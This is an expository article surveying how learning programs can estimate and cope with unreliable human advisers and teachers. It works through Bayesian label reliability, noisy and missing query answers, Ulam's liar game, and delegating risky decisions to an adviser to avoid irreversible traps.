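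A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, found the method sound but objected that counting labels amounts to converting them into values, which Griffith and colleagues said they avoided. Even so, the labels don't change the task's reward, so the learner doesn't count later benefits twice. It might do so if it added a teacher's ratings to the immediate reward.

Because only the difference between the two counts matters, three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones count for as much as 53 "right" and 50 "wrong". But an adviser who is correct 80 per cent of the time should give about 82 of 103 labels in favour of the better action. A split of 53 to 50 therefore suggests that C is much lower than 0.8, or that a hidden variable is affecting the labels. A learner with a fixed C does not take this evidence into account.

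### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose the learner assumes C = 1, and the person labels the umbrella "right" three times and "wrong" once. If the umbrella is best, the probability of these labels is 1³ × 0 = 0, because an infallible person would never have called it wrong. If the hat is best, the probability is 0³ × 1 = 0. Bayes' rule gives no answer, because it requires dividing zero by zero. The shorter formula doesn't apply here either, although it produces a probability of 1 for D = 2 and C = 1, because deriving it involved dividing by (1−C)^w, which is zero in this case. A learner that is certain that its adviser is infallible has to look for a third explanation, which is how Innes and Lascarides' learner concludes that a variable is missing.

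High values of C below 1 don't cause this breakdown, but they make the learner very confident after very few labels:

| Assumed reliability | Surplus of 1 | Surplus of 2 | Surplus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

If the learner has no other evidence, every value of C above 0.5 leads to the same choice, the action that most labels favour. The exact value matters when the learner weighs labels against other evidence. Suppose its own records correctly favour the hat by 20 to 1, and an adviser with a true reliability of 0.7 wrongly recommends the umbrella twice, which has a 9 per cent chance of happening in two labels. A learner that knows C is 0.7 treats the two labels as odds of 5.4 to 1 for the umbrella and still chooses the hat, while one that assumes 0.95 treats them as odds of 361 to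 1 and switches to the umbrella.

Setting C too low wastes good advice. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) simulated a vehicle that had to cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 tiles, a fifth of which were holes. Before the vehicle set out, an adviser scored some tiles as good or bad. The program discounted the scores by an uncertainty between 0 and 1 and used them to adjust the vehicle's initial policy. The adviser was either another program or one of the researchers. Both had full information about the lake, so the experiment varied the weight given to the advice but not its accuracy.

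The vehicle earned one point for each successful crossing. Without advice it averaged 698 points in 10,000 attempts. With advice, the averages over 30 runs were:

| Uncertainty | Program advising on all tiles | Researcher advising on 10% of tiles | Researcher advising on 5% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the improvement over no advice was not statistically significant. The same researcher's advice on a tenth of the tiles could get the vehicle across almost every time or make little difference, depending on how much weight the program gave it.

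### Why advice alone cannot reveal reliability

Suppose an adviser comments on many identical wet mornings and favours the umbrella over the hat on 80 per cent of them. The adviser may be right 80 per cent of the time because the umbrella is better, or wrong 80 per cent of the time because the hat is. Both possibilities produce the same pattern of advice, so the learner cannot distinguish them from the advice alone, however much it receives.

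If the learner considers both advisers and both actions equally likely at first, three remarks in favour of the umbrella have these probabilities:

| | Umbrella is best | Hat is best |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right 80% of the time | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| Adviser right 20% of the time | 0.008 | 0.512 |

Both columns add up to 0.52, so the learner still gives the umbrella a probability of one half. It now knows that the umbrella is best if the adviser is good and the hat is best if the adviser is bad, but it doesn't know which adviser it has.

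Prior trust breaks the tie, but it also limits how confident the learner can become. If the learner begins 90 per cent sure that the adviser is the good one, three remarks raise the probability of the umbrella to 89 per cent. Further remarks in the same proportions can bring it close to 90 per cent but no higher, because the learner's confidence in the advice can't exceed its initial trust in the adviser. A learner that assumes C = 0.8 has no such limit and soon becomes almost certain.

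An honest adviser can still be wrong most of the time, for example by mixing up the buttons for "right" and "wrong". Designers usually rule this out by assuming that C is above 0.5. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is based on what they know about people, not on the advice.

Consistency is a poor measure of an adviser's reliability. A learner that rated advisers by how rarely they contradict themselves would treat someone with a firm false belief about hats as infallible.

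Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a related result about human preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split any explanation of behaviour into what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever it rains may want to stay dry and choose well, want to get wet and always choose the worst way to do it, or have no preference and act out of habit. Watching for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same actions. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since they show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. A program therefore has to assume something about how people choose before it can infer what they want.

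A learner can estimate an adviser's reliability more easily when the adviser's claims concern a task with its own rewards, because the learner can compare those claims with the results.

### Checking advice against known answers

Suppose the learner in the table above takes the umbrella on one wet morning and the hat on another, and scores 8 and 2. If the scores don't vary by chance, it now knows the umbrella is best, so only the first column of the table still applies. The three remarks then favour the hypothesis that the adviser is reliable by 0.512 to 0.008, or 64 to 1. The learner can use this estimate of reliability when the same adviser comments on choices it hasn't tried.

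This check requires the learner to act against the advice at least once. If the advice was right, the learner loses 6 points by wearing the hat on a wet morning. If rewards vary by chance, the learner needs more trials and loses these points more often.

The learner can avoid some of the loss by testing the adviser on questions that someone it trusts can already answer. It needs to ask a fair number of them. If an adviser gets 16 out of 20 right, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for C runs from about 0.56 to 0.94, so a single remark could justify odds anywhere from 1.3 to 1 to about 16 to 1. With 160 right out of 200, the interval narrows to about 0.74 to 0.85, and the odds to between about 3 to 1 and 6 to 1.

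Both checks assume that the adviser is as reliable on new questions as on the ones tested. The adviser at the window who can't see rain through fog would pass any test held on clear mornings. A learner that suspected fog mattered could estimate C separately for clear and foggy mornings, but it would need enough test cases for each.

### Comparing several advisers

If several advisers make mistakes independently, the learner can estimate their reliability from how often they agree. Advisers with reliabilities C₁ and C₂ agree on a choice between two actions when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement A satisfies

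2A − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1)

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74 per cent of choices, Ann and Carol on 66 per cent, and Ben and Carol on 62 per cent. The left-hand side of the equation is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is Ann's (2C − 1)². Her 2C − 1 is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, so her reliability is 0.9 or 0.1. The same method gives Ben 0.8 or 0.2 and Carol 0.7 or 0.3.

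The learner still can't tell whether all three advisers are usually right or all three are usually wrong. But it now needs only one more fact to find out, such as how Ann does on a few test questions.

These estimates also let the learner do better than a simple vote. Suppose an adviser with a reliability of 0.9 recommends the hat and two with 0.7 recommend the umbrella. The first adviser gives odds of 9 to 1 for the hat, and the other two together give 5.4 to 1 for the umbrella. The learner should side with the minority, though the combined odds for the hat are only about 1.7 to 1.

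A large number of advisers can make up for the low reliability of each. Singleton and Booth (2024), in *Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources*, trace this idea to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, if the voters are independent and each is more reliable than chance. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority among 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority among 101 voters about 98 per cent. When each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority among 101 voters is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

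The method above requires the advisers' errors to be independent. If three advisers repeat the same forecast, they always agree, so the method would rate each of them as infallible even when the forecast was wrong.

Singleton and Booth study sources whose knowledge is limited in scope, without using probabilities. Each source reports everything that seems possible to it. In their example, a doctor can tell whether a patient has at least one of two conditions, p and q, but not which. A technician has a test for p but none for q. The first patient has only q. The doctor's reports show that the patient has at least one condition, and the technician's rule out p, so together they identify q, which neither source could do alone.

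The second patient has both conditions. The doctor gives the same reports as before, and the technician's reports confirm p, which leaves q undecided. This patient is still useful for learning about the technician, who reports both that q may be present and that it may be absent, which shows that the technician cannot detect it.

Singleton and Booth prove that no method can distinguish two worlds in which the sources would make the same reports, and that a suitable method can eventually settle everything else. They also find that the facts are easier to establish when the sources are expert on different things, but that a source's expertise is easier to map when it is narrow, because each case then shows how the source treats a larger share of the possible situations. To map a source that can recognise every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, a learner would need at least 1,023 different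 cases.

To reach the truth, the learner also has to trust sources provisionally. If a source has reported that p may be true but not that it may be false, the learner should assume for now that the source can tell whether p is true, and drop that assumption if the source later reports that p may be false. This works because Singleton and Booth assume that every source eventually reports everything it considers possible and never rules out the truth. Under this assumption, sources can be ignorant but cannot be sure of something false.

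### Estimating reliability while learning a task

A learner often has to judge the adviser while still learning the task. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, studied this with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. The learner sees an expert's payoffs but not the expert's actions.

An expert who always acts well can be useless in this situation. If the best action has the same payoff in every world the learner considers possible, the expert's payoffs will look the same in all of them. In other cases, a few payoffs are enough to identify the best action. In one simulation, the learner had to work out which of 500 possible worlds it was in, each with 50 actions. The best action in the true world always earned exactly 2 points. After seeing five of the expert's payoffs, the learner chose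 the best action from the start in every run.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues then gave learners payoffs from experts without telling them that the experts were unreliable. One expert was mistaken, and sometimes picked at random from the actions other than the best one. At worst, learners did no better with this expert's payoffs than with no expert. As the expert chose well more often, they reached good performance, though more slowly than with a perfect expert. A misleading expert, which did more damage, mixed genuine payoffs with ones chosen to suggest a different world, where the action that looked best was actually a bad choice. Learners did worse than with no expert when genuine payoffs were rare, but still found the best action when genuine payoffs were common enough.

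Another simulation tested whether a learner could discover that its expert was unreliable. There were 500 possible worlds and 20 actions, and the expert took the best action half of the time and a random one otherwise. One learner used only its own results. A second assumed the expert was always right, and a third kept a running estimate of how often the expert took each action. At each step, the second and third learners chose between their own result and the expert's, taking whichever they expected to reveal more about the best action.

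When the expert's payoffs could reveal nothing, all three learners did about equally well. In the worlds where the best action always had a payoff of 2, the trusting learner kept losing heavily. The set-up suggests this happened because a learner that is sure it is watching the best action must give the true world a probability of zero as soon as it sees the expert get a payoff other than 2. Assuming C = 1 for a person who gives labels leads to the same failure. The third learner recognised that the expert was unreliable and relied on its own results instead.

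So the third learner protected itself mainly by ignoring the expert. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also assume that the expert's habits never change and that the expert can't invent payoffs, but an adviser who speaks can invent a payoff simply by misremembering.

### Learners that obey without estimating

Some recent simulations vary an adviser's accuracy but let the learner follow whatever advice it gets. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) had a program find its way across a grid to a goal that moved every ten episodes. Five simulated teachers each specialised in one position of the goal, and the program consulted the one that specialised in the current position. Mesto and Cruz varied how often the teachers were available and how often they were right, using five levels of each from 0.2 to 1, and ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times. All the teachers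 in a run were equally accurate, and when they were wrong, they recommended the worst possible action.

| Teachers | Average reward | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| Availability and accuracy 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| Availability and accuracy 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| Availability and accuracy 1 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Mesto and Cruz report that teaching helped only when accuracy and availability were both at least about 0.6, and that accuracy mattered more. This threshold applies to a program that always obeys and to teachers whose mistakes are as harmful as possible, so it isn't a general minimum for useful advice. A learner that knew its teachers were right only 20 per cent of the time could have used their advice to identify and avoid the worst action.

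Some error appeared to help in a separate test, in which the teachers were wrong about the goal's position. With a typical error of one square in each direction, the program reached the goal in 77 per cent of episodes, compared with 66 per cent when the teachers knew the exact position. With an error of three squares, the figure fell to 41 per cent. Mesto and Cruz suggest that slightly inaccurate advice made the program explore more.

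In Mesto and Cruz's other main experiment, the program chose among five teachers trained with different rewards for the same goal. 93 per cent of the time, it picked the teacher with the lowest reward for reaching the goal, which they interpret as a preference for caution. They explain that the program chose whichever teacher had the highest running total, and that early failures reduced the total less for teachers with small penalties. But one of the other teachers had a smaller penalty for each step and a larger reward for the goal, so this can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also compared reward schemes rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a program can find its most reliable teacher.

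Storing and reusing advice can multiply an adviser's mistakes. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) describes a program that saves each piece of advice and reuses it in situations that look similar. When a simulated four-legged robot was learning to walk, two versions of the program reused advice about 120,000 and 127,000 times on average. Storage helped the robot early in training, when the adviser was always right.

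Liang and Cruz repeated the walking task with an adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time, and found that their method, like others, was still sensitive to mistakes. The program averages up to five similar pieces of advice and rejects them if they differ too much, but it doesn't check whether they are correct. Reusing a remark also provides no new evidence for it. If a learner entered ten uses of one remark into Griffith and colleagues' formula as ten separate labels, with C = 0.8, it would calculate odds of about a million to one instead of 4 to 1.

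### Accurate advice that does harm

A high reliability estimate doesn't guarantee that a program will use advice well. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) trained a program on a simplified version of the video game Kangaroo, in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its young. They added a seemingly harmless rule, to go up whenever it was on a ladder, by raising the value of going up. The kangaroo then got stuck in a loop, climbing down ladders so that it could climb up them again.

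Going up a ladder was a sensible move in this game, so lowering C because the adviser was unreliable would not have addressed the problem. When the program raised the value of an action on the ladder, it also raised the value of being on the ladder, which rewarded going back there. Advise uses labels only to judge which action is best in a given state, so the same rule would not have made the ladder itself more attractive.

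Golivand and colleagues measured the effect by counting how many rules the program's final policy followed from a reference list written by the language model GPT-5. With no enemies in the game, the program followed all three rules both without advice and with the ladder rule alone. It followed only two when the researchers combined the ladder rule with extra rewards meant to guide the program.

Golivand and colleagues had more success when the program asked for advice in the states where it was least certain which action to take. In a version of the game with a monkey as an enemy, the program followed one of four reference rules without advice. It followed three when it could request up to three pieces of advice, and all four when the expert also named the conditions that justified each action. In Seaquest, a submarine game, naming the conditions raised the share of reference rules followed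 from 44 to 75 per cent. For example, the expert could say that the submarine should surface because its oxygen was low, so the program would not link surfacing to the nearby divers. They leave modelling the expert's reliability to future work.

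## Learning from answers when some are wrong or withheld

Golivand and colleagues' program could choose when to ask for advice. Learning theorists study learners that choose every question, and can often prove how many questions a task requires. They first assumed that the teacher answers every question correctly, and later worked out how many more questions a learner needs for each kind of wrong or withheld answer.

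*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes several kinds of question a learner can ask a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the rule it is trying to learn covers a particular example. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is right. The teacher says yes or gives a counterexample, an example that the proposed rule gets wrong.

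Suppose a newcomer wants to learn when the local school closes. The school closes if there is snow and ice, or if the heating is broken. Theorists call this kind of rule a monotone DNF formula. It lists alternatives, called terms, each a set of conditions that must all hold. No condition begins with "not", so if the school is closed, another condition becoming true can never reopen it.

The newcomer first proposes that the school never closes. The teacher gives a counterexample, a day with snow, ice and a power cut. The newcomer then asks whether the school would still close if each condition were left out in turn. It would not close with only ice and a power cut, so the newcomer keeps snow. It would not close with only snow and a power cut, so the newcomer keeps ice. It would close with only snow and ice, so the newcomer drops the power cut and proposes the term "snow and ice" as the rule.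 The next counterexample is a day with broken heating.

For a rule with n conditions and m terms, this method of Angluin's takes at most mn membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries. A rule with 20 conditions and five terms takes at most 100 membership queries and six equivalence queries, although 20 conditions allow more than a million different days. Angluin later proved that no method using equivalence queries alone can learn all such rules in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n and m.

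One false answer can spoil this method. If the teacher mistakenly says the school would close with only ice and a power cut, the newcomer drops snow and ends up with the false term "ice and a power cut".

### Finding a number when one answer may be false

The mildest kind of fallible teacher makes at most a fixed number of mistakes. Mathematicians study this case with a game in which one player thinks of a number between one and a million and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. In 1976 Stanisław Ulam asked how many questions it would take if one or two answers could be false. Andrzej Pelc solved the problem for one false answer in 1987, and a million numbers require 25 questions.

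A simple count shows why 24 questions are too few. With q questions, there are 2^q possible sequences of answers. Each number can produce q + 1 of them, one with no false answer and q with a single false answer in one of the q positions. No sequence can belong to two numbers, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. With N numbers, this requires

N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q

For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25,000,000 and the right side is 16,777,216, so the condition fails. With 25 questions, the two sides are 26,000,000 and 33,554,432, so it holds.

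The following strategy shows that 25 questions are enough, which the count alone doesn't prove. The questioner first asks for each of the number's 20 binary digits. The answers give a number x. Either x is correct or one digit is wrong, which leaves at most 21 candidates. The questioner then asks whether the number is x or any of five other candidates.

- If the answer is no, either this answer was false and the number is x, or an earlier answer was false and the number is one of the remaining 15. Either way, the answerer has used up the mistake, and four true answers can identify one of 16 candidates.
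- If the answer is yes, the questioner asks whether the number is x. A second yes settles it. A no leaves six candidates and no more mistakes, so three further questions are enough.

Asking every question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, would take up to 41 questions. The better strategy uses only five questions to find the mistake. For two false answers, the same kind of count shows that at least 29 questions are needed.

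In a note on the game, Krieger gives the exact condition for one false answer. If N is even, it is the inequality above. If N is odd, q − 1 is added to the left side, because no question can divide an odd number of candidates equally. With nine numbers and six questions, the inequality above holds, since 63 is less than 64, but the added 5 raises the left side to 68, so a seventh question is necessary.

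These results hold whichever answer is wrong. The proof in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* even lets the answerer play without choosing a number in advance, as long as some number always fits all the answers but one. An honest person who makes one mistake can't make the number harder to find than this opponent can.

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a survey, distinguishes two limits on the share of false answers. One applies at every point in the questioning, and the other, which is weaker, applies only to the total. With a 10 per cent limit and 100 answers, the first ten could all be false under the weaker limit, but at most one of them could be false under the stronger.

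### Labels with random errors

A teacher who makes random mistakes will make more of them as the learner asks for more labels, so the number of mistakes has no fixed limit. In *Learning from Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1987) studied a learner that receives random examples, each labelled wrongly with probability r, independently of the others. They relaxed the learner's goal from finding the exact rule to probably finding one that is wrong on at most a small share ε of examples.

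Their learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees only when a label is wrong, so its rate of disagreement is r. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of examples disagrees with the false labels where the rule is right and with the true labels where it is wrong. Its rate is

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = r + ε(1 − 2r)

The learner therefore has to detect a difference of ε(1 − 2r). Halving a difference makes it about four times as expensive to detect, so the number of examples in Angluin and Laird's bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r)². For a rule that is wrong on 10 per cent of examples, this gives:

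| Error rate r | Disagreement of the true rule | Disagreement of the wrong rule | Growth in the number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 30% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

A learner needs few extra examples when its teacher is wrong 10 per cent of the time but many more at 40 per cent, and at 50 per cent the labels carry no information. The table slightly understates the value of a perfect teacher, because a learner that knows every label is right can reject a rule after a single disagreement, which takes fewer examples than comparing rates of disagreement.

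Angluin and Laird's learner doesn't need to be given r in advance. If r is below one half and the true rule is among the candidates, the learner can estimate r from the lowest rate of disagreement between any candidate and the answers. Angluin and Laird showed that, even with enough examples, finding the best rule is intractable in general, though they found a polynomial-time method for one important class of logical formulas.

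### Why asking again may not help

A learner that can ask questions can repeat each one and take the majority answer. This works if each answer has an independent chance of being wrong, as when a noisy line garbles a message. At an error rate of 0.1, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. At 0.4, the learner needs about 130 answers to do as well. At an error rate of 0.1, it would have to ask each of 100 questions 13 times to have a 99 per cent chance of getting them all right. The learner can then use the majority answers in any method designed for a perfect teacher.

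Repeating a question does not help if errors are persistent, meaning that the same question always gets the same answer. The adviser with a false belief about hats, for example, would give the same wrong answer all 13 times.

Persistent errors are at least as hard to handle as fresh ones, because a learner that gets fresh errors can make them persistent by keeping only the first answer to each question. This loses information, since two different answers to the same question show that one of them is wrong. With persistent errors, a learner has to compare answers to different but related questions. For example, if the school closes with snow and ice, it must also close with snow, ice and a power cut, so a no to the second question would contradict a yes to the first.

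### A teacher who sometimes does not know

Angluin and Slonim (1994), in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, used such connections to learn monotone DNF rules exactly when some answers are missing. Each possible example has an independent probability p of being one the teacher can't answer, and asking again doesn't help. The teacher's other answers are all correct, including those to equivalence queries.

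Suppose the newcomer has reached a day with snow, ice, a power cut and wind, which has two conditions too many. The school still closes if either the power cut or the wind is left out. The newcomer gets stuck only if the teacher doesn't know the answer for either day, which has a probability of 1/4 if p is 1/2. Over the whole process, the probability of getting stuck at least two conditions away from a term is at most 1/2.

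If the newcomer gets stuck only one condition away from a missing term, that term is one of the days the teacher couldn't answer about. The newcomer therefore adds all of those days to the rule as provisional terms and deletes any that counterexamples show to be wrong. Each attempt finds a new term with probability at least 1/2, so the expected number of attempts is at most two per term.

With half of the answers missing, the expected number of queries grows as mn², compared with mn for membership queries to a perfect teacher. If more answers are missing, the learner has to try leaving out several conditions at once. With 90% missing, it has to try leaving out up to four at once for the guarantee to hold, and the number of queries for each term grows as n⁵. The guarantee is also only probabilistic, because the teacher might by chance know none of the answers.

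*Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Eiron, 2002) gives a method whose expected number of queries grows as (mn/(1 − p))². Doubling the number of conditions multiplies this bound by 4 at any p, whereas n⁵ grows by a factor of 32. A teacher who answers one question in ten is therefore much more useful than the 1994 method suggested. *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle* (Goldman and Mathais) extends the approach to rules that can include "not", if the number of terms is limited.

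Some false answers are no harder to handle than missing ones. If the teacher sometimes says no when the answer is yes, but never the reverse, Angluin and Slonim's learner can treat every no as a possible "I don't know". A false yes is harder to handle because it leads the learner to drop a condition that the term needs.

The method also depends on the gaps being random. Angluin and Slonim describe a teacher who can't answer about any example in which two particular conditions both hold, which is a quarter of all examples. Suppose those conditions are snow and ice, and every term of the true rule includes both. The teacher can then answer only about days when the school stays open, so the membership queries give no useful information and learning can take exponential time. The learner can cope with even half of the answers missing if the gaps are random.

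### Mistakes in the worst places

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, assumed that missing and wrong answers fall wherever they do the most damage. "Malicious" describes this worst case and doesn't require a dishonest teacher. To keep learning possible, they limited missing and wrong answers to at most ℓ examples. Repeating a membership query gets the same answer, and equivalence queries still get correct answers.

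Angluin and colleagues were partly responding to an attempt to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The program asked people about shapes halfway between a 5 and a 7, and got very inconsistent answers. It may not matter how a program classifies such shapes, so they defined two standards of success. Under the nonstrict standard, the learner's rule must be right about every example except those the teacher couldn't classify. Under the strict standard, it must be right about those too.

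They proved these bounds for monotone DNF rules, and the last column applies them to 20 conditions, five terms and ten affected examples:

| Answers to membership queries | Equivalence queries | Membership queries | Most queries in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | m + 1 | mn | 6 and 100 |
| ℓ missing, nonstrict standard | m + 1 | n(m + ℓ) | 6 and 300 |
| ℓ missing, strict standard | m + ℓ + 1 | n(m + ℓ) | 16 and 300 |
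| ℓ false | Grows as m + nℓ | Grows as mn² + ℓn³ | 216 and 43,050 |

Ten false answers can therefore add far more work than ten missing ones, though the figures are upper limits, and Angluin and colleagues left open whether a better method exists.

In their method for handling false answers, the learner trusts counterexamples over everything else. Before asking about a day, the learner checks whether an earlier counterexample already implies the answer. If a counterexample shows that the school stays open on a day when the learner's rule would close it, the learner deletes every term responsible and never adds them again. Each such counterexample corrects at least one false answer, so the corrections must eventually end.

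The same idea works for many other kinds of rule. The learner runs a method designed for a perfect teacher until a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer. It then keeps the counterexamples, discards everything else and starts again. Each restart removes at least one false answer for good, so there are at most ℓ restarts. Between restarts, the answers fit the true rule with a few exceptions. The method can handle these exceptions as long as adding them to a rule produces another rule of the same kind that is not much longer. This is true of decision trees, for example.

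In some tasks, no other question can make up for a missing answer. Suppose a key is in one of 1,024 lockers, and the learner can ask for the ten binary digits of the locker's number. With a perfect teacher, ten questions are enough. If the teacher doesn't know any of the digits, the learner has to try the lockers one by one, and may need 1,023 attempts. Angluin and colleagues prove that for tasks of this kind, the work required can roughly double with each missing answer.

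Another of their examples shows why a teacher should admit ignorance. In an adapted version, four of 20 wires are live, and the learner can ask about single wires or propose a set of four. A wrong proposal reveals only that it is wrong. If the teacher admits not knowing about four of the wires, asking about all 20 leaves the learner at most six combinations to try. If the teacher wrongly says that the four live wires are dead, all 20 get the same answer, and the learner may have to rule out 4,844 of the 4,845 combinations.

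### Learning what the teacher does not know

A teacher may not know the answers for a whole kind of situation. Suppose the teacher knows that the school closes in snow with ice and stays open without snow, but not what happens in snow without ice. If each day is described by 20 yes-or-no conditions, the teacher can't answer for a quarter of all possible days, or 262,144. The bounds of Angluin and colleagues would then allow more than five million membership queries, more than the total number of possible days.

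But the gap itself takes only a few words to describe, and *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994) makes use of this. Its teacher can say "I don't know" only if the answer doesn't follow from the teacher's other answers. For example, a teacher who knows that the school closes in snow and ice must also know that it closes in snow, ice and wind.

The learner also has a different goal, which is to reproduce the teacher's knowledge exactly by sorting every example into "yes", "no" and "the teacher doesn't know". It can represent this knowledge as a set of ordinary rules, answering "yes" if every rule gives "yes", "no" if every rule gives "no", and "don't know" otherwise. For the teacher above, the two rules are "closes in snow" and "closes in snow and ice", which give different answers only when there is snow without ice.

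The work needed to learn depends on the length of this description of the teacher's knowledge, not on how many examples the gaps contain. Frazier and colleagues found efficient methods for knowledge made up of a fixed number of monotone DNF rules or decision trees, among others. Gaps can still make learning harder. Rules made up of Horn clauses, such as "if there is snow and ice, the buses stop", can be learned efficiently from a perfect teacher. With a consistently ignorant teacher, they become as hard to learn as DNF rules that can include "not", for which no efficient method was known.

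In the more recent *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026), a teacher who can't answer yes or no can say how the question relates to others. For example, a teacher might not know whether the school closes in snow alone, but could say that if it does, it also closes in snow and wind. This doesn't settle either case immediately, but a later answer about one may settle the other.

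### The answers that must still be correct

All three models of fallible teachers assume correct answers to equivalence queries. Angluin and Slonim point out that the learner stops looking for mistakes once the teacher approves a rule, so it fails if that rule is wrong. A person who can't answer every question about single days probably can't check a whole rule.

But the answers don't have to come from the same person. The newcomer can use the current rule to predict each morning whether the school will close, and treat every wrong prediction as a counterexample. Angluin and Slonim justify their assumption this way, since the membership queries go to a fallible teacher while the counterexamples come from what actually happens.

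The learner can also test its rule on a random sample. If a rule is wrong on 1 per cent of days, a sample of 300 days has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the error. A rule that passes may still be wrong about rare cases, so the learner gives up the guarantee of an exact rule. If 10 per cent of the labels in the sample are false, even the true rule will disagree with about 30 of them, and the learner again has to compare rules by how often they disagree with the labels.

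*CEDAR* (2026) applies this division of labour to a program that acts on instructions in an environment. A language model answers the membership queries, and the program uses the answers to build a diagram of the steps that should lead to the goal. The program stores the answers and reconciles those that are inconsistent, but this can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. To find such mistakes, the program carries out the steps in the environment. If they reach the goal in the diagram but not in the environment, the program records the sequence as a counterexample and revises the diagram.

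The program stops learning when it carries out a plan successfully, but one success does not show that the whole diagram is correct. Each counterexample also requires a failed attempt, so this kind of correction is suitable only where the learner can recover from its failures.

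## Asking for help where errors cannot be undone

A surgical robot or a spacecraft may not get the chance to learn from a failed attempt. In such tasks, a learner can hand a risky decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser can choose badly much of the time and still be useful, but must avoid irreversible mistakes.

### Why trial and error fails

Suppose a machine has two levers, and the learner must pull one in every round. One lever gives 1 point per pull. The other breaks the machine, which then gives nothing for ever. The broken machine is a trap, and the learner cannot tell from the levers which one leads to it. Say the learner pulls the left lever first with probability p. Its first pull then breaks the machine with probability p if the left lever is the bad one, and 1 − p if the right one is. In one of these cases, the probability is at least a half. *Delegative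 Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example like this to show that no method can guarantee good results in every task that contains traps.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume away the problem of irreversible errors. Some assume that the learner can recover from every mistake. Others assume that the task is divided into episodes and that the learner returns to the start after each one. Others compare the learner only with what it could still achieve from its current position, so a learner that has broken the machine is rated as perfect because no learner could obtain any more reward from it.

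Kosoy points out that learners that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. Innes and Lascarides's learner takes a random action one time in ten. If one of four available actions led to a trap, the learner would have a 2.5 per cent chance of taking it at random on each step, and about an 8 per cent chance of avoiding the trap for 100 steps.

The learner therefore needs some knowledge of the traps before it acts. Designers could write this knowledge as formal rules, but people often know what is dangerous without being able to state it exactly, and may find it easier to show the learner what to do.

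### Handing over a decision

In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner either acts or delegates in each round. If it delegates, the adviser chooses and carries out an action, and the learner sees the action and the resulting state.

Kosoy defines an action as leading into a trap if it lowers the achievable value even in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for more as γ rises, so the loss from a mistake the learner can recover from shrinks towards zero.

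Let υ(a|s) be the probability that the adviser takes action a in state s. The adviser is "ε-sane" if two conditions hold in every state:

- υ(a|s) = 0 for every action a that leads into a trap;
- υ(a|s) > ε for at least one action that is best in the long run.

When the adviser takes an action, the learner can infer that the action does not lead into a trap. The adviser must be infallible about traps, but can otherwise choose badly most of the time. If no action leads into a trap, even an adviser who acts at random is ε-sane, as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of actions.

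Suppose the machine has a third lever that does nothing. The adviser pulls this idle lever 90 per cent of the time and the lever that scores a point 10 per cent of the time, and never pulls the lever that breaks the machine. A learner that always delegated would average 0.1 points per round. But a learner that knows one lever is a trap can identify it after seeing the adviser pull the other two. It can then pull the scoring lever every time and average 1 point per round, ten times as much as its adviser.

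In general, the learner starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the environment responds and how the adviser behaves. The learner considers an action safe if every hypothesis it has not yet discarded gives the adviser a positive probability of taking it:

υᵏ(a|s) > 0 for every surviving hypothesis k

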